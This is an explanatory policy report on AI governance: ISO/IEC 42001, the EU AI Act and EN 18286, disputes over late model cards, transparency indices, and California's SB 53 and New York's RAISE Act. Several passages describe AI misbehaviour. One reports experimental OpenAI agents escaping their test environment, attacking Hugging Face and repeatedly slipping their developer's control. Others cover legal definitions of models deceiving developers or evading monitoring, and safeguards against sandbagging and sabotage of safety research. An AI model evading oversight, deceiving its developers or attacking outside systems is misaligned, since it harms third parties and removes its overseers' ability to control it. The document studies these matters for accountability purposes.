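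The vendor also chooses its own risk criteria. For example, two vendors could sell identical software that wrongly rejects 5.8 percent of qualified applicants overall and 40 percent of qualified women aged 50 and over. If one vendor allows no more than 10 percent in any group, its software fails and the vendor has to act. If the other limits only the overall rate, to 8 percent, its software passes.

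The second vendor isn't completely in the clear, since it has to consider effects on groups of people, and a good auditor would ask how it had done so. But it could write down the risk to older women, have the designated manager accept it, and keep its certificate. (It might also have the tidier failure log.)

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and no limit on dangerous capabilities. A frontier developer could hold a certificate and still release a model it rates Critical for cybersecurity, provided it followed its own process for deciding to do so. According to a note in the standard, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

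The objection is right about product safety, and buying the ranking software because of the certificate would be a mistake. But if two vendors' products do equally well on the employer's own applicants, a certificate that covers the ranking software is a decent reason to prefer the vendor that holds it. Before choosing, the employer should read the certificate's scope, ask for the Statement of Applicability and the vendor's risk criteria, and get error rates for each group.

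### The EU AI Act and EN 18286

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act, though a vendor with European customers may present it that way. The Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, and Article 17 requires the provider of such a system to have a quality management system. That sounds similar to the management system specified in ISO/IEC 42001, but the Act requires several things that the standard doesn't cover.

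BSI, the British standards body, which also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, compared the two in the slides for its *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026).

| What Article 17 needs | What ISO/IEC 42001 provides, according to BSI |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing |
| Design checks and testing for each AI system | Requirements for the process, with optional controls |
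| Procedures for managing data | Optional controls |
| Monitoring of products after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reports of serious incidents to authorities | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing |

Even where ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act cover the same subjects, the standard's optional controls are a problem. A company can leave out a control it considers unnecessary, but it can't opt out of a legal duty in the same way. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office said in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 isn't among the standards the EU is using to support the law.

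The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 to fill this gap and adopted it on 12 July 2026. It sets requirements for a quality management system at organisations in any sector that provide AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It was the first standard ready to support the Act, and others in the same suite will cover other requirements.

Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities then assume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Before publishing the reference, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that authorities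 can still ask questions and rebut the presumption, but the burden of proof moves in the provider's favour.

The Official Journal has published the reference to EN 18286, in Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Sources disagree on whether the standard has reached this stage, mainly because some are out of date. In July, CEN-CENELEC still expected the reference to be published later in the year (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, which links to the decision, gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect. The Commission announced the publication five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

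The presumption is still narrow. EN 18286 deals with the provider's quality management system, so following it doesn't show that the ranking software is accurate, that its training data were suitable or that a person can properly oversee it. The Act has separate requirements for those. Some of the Act's provisions don't apply yet. After the amendments of July 2026, it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October.

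A vendor that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse its risk assessments and assigned responsibilities, but it would need to add the missing parts, such as a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. An employer in the EU should therefore ask the vendor how it meets Article 17 for the ranking software in particular, and not accept the certificate as the answer.

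## Late and missing cards in 2025 and the case for a legal duty

Before 2026, no US law required developers to publish a system card with a new model. Several of the largest developers had promised governments to publish safety reports, but in 2025 some of those reports came late or never appeared. California's legislature then made publication compulsory, on the grounds that voluntary reporting was too uneven.

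### What developers had promised

At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies pledged to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the terms. Each report would cover the company's safety tests, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

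At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and others promised "public transparency" about how they carried out their safety evaluations. They also agreed to explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, were involved in assessing risks. The pledge had a broad exception for information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies were to share the withheld information with their home governments.

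The terms that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline for a report and don't specify whether a "preview" counts as a release. Both pledges were voluntary, so a company that broke one risked only criticism.

### Three releases that tested the promises

| Model | Public release | First card |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
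| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which made it hard to argue that the White House pledge didn't apply. *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, pointed out that Google's announcement didn't mention safety. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

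The card that appeared two weeks later, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was six pages long. In it, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

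Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the card "meager". It lacked key results, such as whether testers had tricked the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. He thought either Google hadn't finished its safety tests before the release, or it had a new policy of withholding results until every Google user had the model. The second explanation is less alarming, but calling the model a "preview" did little to protect anyone, because the public could already use it and Google was offering it widely to American college students.

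A longer report followed in late June, three months after the first release. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). In April, Google had not answered Fortune's question about that testing.

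OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no report on GPT-4.1. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. This is a decent defence under the White House pledge, which covered only models that went beyond the state of the art. But Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which it would hold back a release. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

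xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but it released Grok 4 with no card and took six weeks to publish one. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch reckless, and OpenAI's Boaz Barak called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Both worked for competitors (whose own record wasn't spotless, since OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late). Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. At that point, however, it had not published the results.

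Google and xAI both published model cards sooner for their next big releases. Google DeepMind's list of model cards dates the Gemini 3 Pro card 18 November 2025, and xAI dated its Grok 4.1 card 17 November, in each case the day the model was released. California's governor had already signed SB 53, so it's hard to know whether the criticism or the coming law prompted the change.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

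A few disputed releases can't show how much developers disclose in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the best-known attempt to measure this. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards.

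Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

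The score fell from 58 to 41, but the two years aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators and scored a different set of companies. They kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest, deliberately making several stricter. Seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, but they were also scored on the harder indicators.

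Some companies, however, disclosed less. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, stopped giving the size of its training data. Only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026.

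The indicators on testing bear most directly on the argument over cards.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

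Google, which was scored on Gemini 2.5, isn't among the four companies that published risk results at release. Wan and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the gap between the first and third rows. Good capability scores help sell a model, while publishing a risk could increase a company's liability if someone gets hurt.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

Besides surveying Hugging Face cards, the *AI Transparency Atlas* of December 2025 automatically scores 50 models. For each topic, software searches the web for a developer's public documents. Three language models then label the coverage as detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority label is used. Safety tests and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, make up 45 percent of the total score. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

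Deceptive behaviour was the least documented topic. Each of the 50 models could earn 4 points for it, and together they lost 148 of the 200 available. They also lost 124 of 200 points on hallucinations (NIST's "confabulation") and 116 of 200 on child safety. A school choosing a chatbot would probably want to know about all three.

xAI scored about 80 percent in the Atlas, among the highest of any provider, after tying for last in the Index. The two projects ask different questions. The Index has many indicators on training data, computing power and usage, where xAI disclosed almost nothing, while the Atlas gives more weight to the safety topics that xAI's newer cards cover. The Index also scored an older model, Grok 3. Anyone who quotes a single "transparency score" for a company should therefore explain what it measures.

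There is also some reason to doubt automated scoring. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to help gather information on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average, the agent found material that the human team had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the team had found for 8. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. The three language models in the Atlas could give credit for passages like these.

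### What the scores can't measure

Both projects score what a developer discloses, not how safe its model is. IBM earned its point for risk testing by publishing results on seven kinds of harm. The results ranged from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better, but results of 0.2 would have earned the same point.

The scores also don't show whether a disclosure is true. A scorer checking in the first week whether OpenAI had disclosed GPT-6 Astra's results on health questions would have given full marks, but OpenAI later had to correct those results.

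Developers can also write to raise their scores. The *AI Transparency Atlas* acknowledges that they might concentrate on its most heavily weighted sections and neglect the rest. It responds that vague statements score lower than detailed ones, which makes padding harder but does not address incorrect details.

### California's argument for a duty

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models, and asked a group of experts for advice on what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025.

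The experts considered voluntary disclosure uneven, and they drew a lesson from tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their models' risks. If they share their findings, lawmakers and outside experts can act on evidence they couldn't produce themselves. But tobacco companies also made false statements, so publication alone isn't enough. The group therefore favoured "trust but verify", in which independent evaluators check developers' claims.

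(Rishi Bommasani, the first-named author of the California report, is also one of the leaders of the Transparency Index. Their agreement that companies disclose too little is not the agreement of two independent groups.)

The legislature reached a similar conclusion. In the text of SB 53 on AGORA, it accepts that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but finds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), adds that uneven model cards can falsely suggest that some models are safer than others. A developer that tests thoroughly and reports its findings can look worse than one that publishes only six pages.

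Anthropic supported the bill for a related reason. It already published system cards and a safety framework, but it warned that without a law, companies could face "growing incentives to dial back" their disclosures to compete. The warning fits what happened in 2025, when Bankston described "a race to the bottom". Supporting the bill was also easy for Anthropic, since the law would mostly require competitors to do what Anthropic already did.

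SB 53 does more to require publication than to verify what developers publish. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, in line with the experts' advice, but lawmakers removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The law might not have settled the dispute over GPT-4.1 either. It replaces a company's own opinion of what counts as "frontier" with a threshold of computing power, which is an improvement. But in the 2025 Index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they had used to train their models, and OpenAI scored zero on the whole subject. An outsider who suspected that a company had skipped a required report often couldn't tell whether the law applied.

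### The objections from industry

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they objected to a possible $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to fix violations. The fine depends on how serious the violation is, and $1 million is the maximum, so a missing web address would be unlikely to result in the full amount. The request for time to correct honest mistakes is more reasonable, although 60 days would have covered the entire delay in publishing Grok 4's card.

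They also argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, since small companies can build dangerous models too. The California report similarly cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The argument is a good criticism of the law's stricter duties for large developers, but it is a reason to cover more developers, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about burdens.

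Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Google told the Index that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. IBM disclosed all of this and more, but estimates that its model cost only about $10 million, so its methods are probably worth less to a competitor than Google's.

SB 53, however, requires summaries of risk assessments rather than those figures, and developers can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) argues that it would be better not to require confidential information at all. That would protect secrets more reliably, but readers couldn't tell that anything was missing, whereas a marked redaction gives them something to question.

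CCIA's last objection is that states will impose conflicting rules. It compared California's law with New York's bill as it stood in October 2025.

| | California | New York's bill, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations |

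CCIA gives no estimate of what these differences would cost. A company could often satisfy both states by following the stricter rule, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. For a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, that is probably only a nuisance. But the objection gets stronger with each state that writes its own version, and three states now have one.

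## Transparency reports required by state law since 2026

California's SB 53 applies to very few companies, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models are "large frontier developers", with extra duties, if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a large technology company can't avoid the extra duties by moving its AI research into a small subsidiary. A well-funded start-up with few customers could be a frontier developer but not a large one.

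The computing total includes later work on the model as well as the first training run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is scored on the results. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies.

The law probably does not cover a hiring software vendor that adjusts another company's frontier model. The text on AGORA defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power.

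The fixed threshold may become outdated as algorithms improve. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match one of today's threshold models in four years with an eighth of the computing power and would not have to report anything. This matters more for companies a year or two behind the biggest developers, whose newest models will probably use more computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify which models the law covers, which they often can't do now.

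### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53's reporting duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines in two parts. The first is the scale of the harm: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The second is the model's part in it. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
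- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material. The statute requires both the scale of harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* lists all four as alternatives, which makes the law look much broader than it is.

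It also excludes some risks, including those from information available elsewhere in much the same form and those from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

Ranking software that wrongly rejects thousands of qualified older women would therefore not be a catastrophic risk, even if it broke several other laws.

### One document for the company and one for each model

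A large developer's frontier AI framework covers all its frontier models, while a transparency report covers one model. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports, whatever its revenue.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the relevant part of the statute. In its framework, a large developer must describe its approach to ten things:

1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
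2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
3. reducing the risks that those assessments reveal;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
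7. protecting the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that training produces, from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight.

The list leaves the difficult decisions to the developer. The law sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities, so a developer could choose very high ones and still comply, provided it publishes them and follows its own framework. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither state explicitly requires any particular test. SB 53 also has no rule that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, would have required.

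A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report's seven basic items are easy to provide, as an invented example shows.

| Required item | What a developer might write |
|---|---|
| The developer's website | The address of its home page |
| A way for a person to contact the developer | An email address |
| Release date | 3 March 2027 |
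| Languages the model supports | English, Spanish and 40 others |
| Types of output | Text and images |
| Intended uses | Writing, coding and research |
| General restrictions on use | No weapons work, and no hiring decisions without human review |

A large developer must add four summaries:

1. its assessments of the model's catastrophic risks under its framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
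3. the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
4. anything else it did to follow the framework for this model.

The basic report contains no test results, so a smaller frontier developer could comply with half a page that contains less information than the two-page model card proposed in 2018. The large developer's summaries are more informative, but only about catastrophic risk. An employer choosing hiring software would learn from the last line of the table that it needs human reviewers, but neither version of the report has to include error rates for older women.

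A developer must publish a report when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. For example, SecureBio's access to GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026 would not have triggered a report, but OpenAI's public release in November would have. A model used only by the developer's staff needs no public report, though large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

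### How the law connects the five instruments

The legislature let developers use a system card or model card as the transparency report, which gave legal effect to documents that most of them were already writing.

Including the transparency report in a system card saves work and avoids describing the same tests twice, but it makes the legal report harder to find. The law's section on transparency reports doesn't require developers to mark which passages meet the requirement, so a reader checking a 200-page card has to go through it with the list of required items.

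The framework's first item, on standards, is the other connection. The statute names no standard, but the NIST AI Risk Management Framework is an obvious national candidate and ISO/IEC 42001 an international one. A developer could explain that it organises its risk work around NIST's four functions and that an auditor has certified the management system behind that work to ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate would also be relevant to the ninth item, on internal governance.

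SB 53 therefore has a place for all five instruments. Its connection to NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 is weaker, because developers only have to describe their approach to using standards. The law doesn't require them to get certified or to implement a minimum number of NIST's subcategories.

### When a promise becomes a duty

Since 2026, California has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that violates its framework may therefore be breaking the law, whereas previously it risked embarrassment.

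A developer can still change those rules, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The statute doesn't require the justification to be good, and it doesn't expressly require publication before a release that relies on the change. A developer could loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser rule and publish its justification three weeks later, which would at least give critics a dated document to challenge.

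For large developers, the ban on false or misleading statements also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the required documents, so it appears to cover blog posts and executives' interviews.

A developer might report that its model failed a test of bioweapons knowledge, then find that a configuration error had lowered the score. The exception for reasonable, good-faith statements would probably protect the original statement if the developer had taken reasonable care, but it would be much less likely to protect a developer that knew about the error and left the score online.

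The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements. A developer that sincerely misunderstands its own framework could still violate the separate duty to comply with it. This matters because companies write these frameworks themselves, often in vague language.

A developer may redact a report or framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to explain a redaction only as far as those concerns allow, so outsiders can't check whether the redaction was justified. But it must keep the unredacted version for five years, and the attorney general could seek it in an investigation.

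Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue for them. They apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a half-page transparency report and may not lie about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for breaking either rule.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage; and loss of control. It sets out tiers for assessing what a model can do in each area and explains how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

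Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, but it also decided to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had guided its decisions about extreme risks since 2023. The older policy remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

There is a good argument for keeping the voluntary safety policy separate from the compliance framework, because if every ambition in the policy carried a possible fine, the company's lawyers would want fewer of them. But readers now have to know which document a promise is in. Anthropic praises SB 53 for stopping companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, and that protection is strongest for commitments in the compliance framework. The ban on misleading statements should still apply to what Anthropic says about catastrophic risk in the voluntary policy.

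OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which uses High and Critical ratings, requires extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for some models rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group disagreed about which models the wording of this requirement covered.

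### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

At the start of that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing it without the extra safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a High cybersecurity rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

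The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure about the model's autonomy, since an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that the company should have clarified any ambiguity before release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

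OpenAI had no definitive way to measure the long-range autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, so it relied on substitute tests and staff judgement. According to the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company also had no proof that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as though it did. OpenAI therefore assumed the worse answer on cybersecurity and the better one on autonomy, and the second assumption meant it didn't need the extra safeguards. It may have been right about the model, but the inconsistency is hard to justify by caution alone.

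A court would first have to decide whether OpenAI's framework required the safeguards. If it did, OpenAI's good faith might excuse its statements about compliance, but the text of SB 53 has no good-faith exception for releasing the model without the safeguards. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, OpenAI would not have violated the framework, and other developers might see an advantage in writing ambiguous frameworks.

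No court is known to have considered the allegation. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no public action over the release had followed by early December 2026.

Still, the Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both its rules and an account of the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company chooses its own safety plan and can revise it, so people can at least expect it to follow the current version.

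### The Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI later in the year over a much more serious event. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

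The state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to the local news site Mission Local. A hack that hurts nobody can easily fall outside the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

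The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It doesn't require an injury, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. Outsiders can't tell whether the July attack came close to this category, because that depends on what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* had warned about the narrow wording, saying that lawmakers weakened the duty to report hacking that causes no physical harm.

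The transparency report didn't help in this case either, because the models were experimental and the duty to publish applies to models that a developer makes available to others. The framework was more relevant, since it has to cover risks from internal use.

On 30 September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He announced a suit against OpenAI on 16 November. The suit accuses the company of developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing the state's investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its precautions, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

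The complaint's first page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not SB 53, even though breaking one's own safety rules and misleading people about them sound like violations of SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for fines, while Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works. The state also wouldn't have to prove a risk of 50 casualties to show that a cyberattack was a nuisance. SB 53 could still come into the case, since the unfair-competition law lets the state sue over violations of other statutes.

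The suit is therefore poor evidence that SB 53's penalties work. It does show that the attorney general has other powers when a developer's conduct is dangerous but isn't covered by the newer law.

### What an ordinary reader can do

Anyone can read a developer's framework and transparency report without paying or asking permission. Readers can compare the framework's rules with the company's account of a release, as the Midas Project did, and then publish what they find or send a complaint to the attorney general.

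They can also write to the developer through the contact address in the report, though SB 53 does not require the developer to answer. If they think a critical safety incident has happened, they can report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Members of the public can't sue for the penalties or make the attorney general sue. They have no right to see what a developer redacted, and California's public-records law doesn't give them access to the incident reports. If they suspect that a threshold is too high or a test was too easy, they can criticize it publicly but can't force anyone to change it.

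Employees who work on critical safety incidents have stronger rights. They can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a violation or a serious danger.

Reason Foundation worries that reporting could become a formality, producing data that nobody learns from. The seven basic items are already close to that. The summaries of risk assessments could be more useful, but only if somebody reads them closely. So far, watchdogs and bloggers who have no enforcement power have done much of that work.

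### New York's RAISE Act after the amendment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a noticeably different law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. Many guides still describe the earlier text. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), for example, was updated in August but still says the amendment is moving through the legislature.

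The amended act uses California's definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk, and it requires the framework and the transparency report to have the same contents as under California's law. A developer could therefore write one set of documents for both states. Gluck sets out the remaining differences, which are mostly about administration and enforcement.

| | California | New York, as amended |
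|---|---|---|
| Universities doing academic research | No exemption | Exempt |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Court orders as well as fines | Not in SB 53 | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act |
| Registration with the state | None | Required for large developers |
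| Changes to definitions | The legislature must pass them | The regulator can make rules |

The amendment removed much of the conflict that the technology industry had complained about in October 2025, but the shorter reporting deadline survived.

Registration is the most useful addition for outsiders. A large frontier developer must file a statement with New York's Department of Financial Services listing its main owners, its offices and three people to contact. It must renew the statement every two years or when the information materially changes, and pay a share of the programme's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The department publishes a list of the developers that have filed, which makes it easier to see who accepts that the law applies to them, but doesn't establish whether a particular model crossed the computing threshold.

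If a developer appears to be breaking its own framework, New York's attorney general can ask a judge to order it to comply, whereas SB 53 lets California seek a fine. The order is probably the greater threat to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Illinois follows the same basic model and adds annual independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares all three laws, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, even as the federal government opposes state regulation of frontier AI.

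The federal government could still challenge or override these three state laws, even though the states agree. A presidential order of December 2025 aimed to limit state AI laws, and KPMG considers it unclear whether the administration will challenge these. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Anthropic wants Congress to pass a national law requiring public frameworks, system cards and whistleblower protection, which would keep most of what California requires.

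### Other publications called transparency reports

Several companies publish reports with "transparency" in the title that have little to do with these laws. Microsoft's annual *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes how the whole company governs its AI, including its policies, reviews and customer support. It can help a buyer understand Microsoft's general approach, but it isn't a report on a newly released frontier model.

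Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a section of its website, collects summaries of the company's model tests, figures on matters such as banned accounts, and its voluntary commitments. The hub covers some of the same subjects as an SB 53 report, so a reader looking for the legal document could reasonably start there, but would need to check it against the items the law requires.

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts reports in which participating organisations answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code. The shared questions make the answers easier to compare across companies and countries. But each report covers an organisation's practices in general, so it can't replace the report that California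 requires when a developer releases a particular model.

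## Reports and audits that go to regulators

The largest AI developers now write confidential safety documents. In the EU, these go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and in California they go to the Office of Emergency Services. Illinois will require developers to open their records to outside auditors from 2028, and a White House task force wants developers to hire such auditors by 31 December 2026.

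### Reasons for secrecy, and what it costs

Security is the best reason to keep a document private. A full account of how a developer guards its model weights would help anyone who wanted to steal them. OpenAI withheld its pandemic experts' detailed findings for a similar reason. Sharing such material with a regulator is much less risky than publishing it, although regulators are sometimes hacked.

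Trade secrets are a real concern, but mostly when information is published. The AI Office doesn't sell a competing model, so Google's worry about revealing its computing figures is a weak argument against filing them confidentially.

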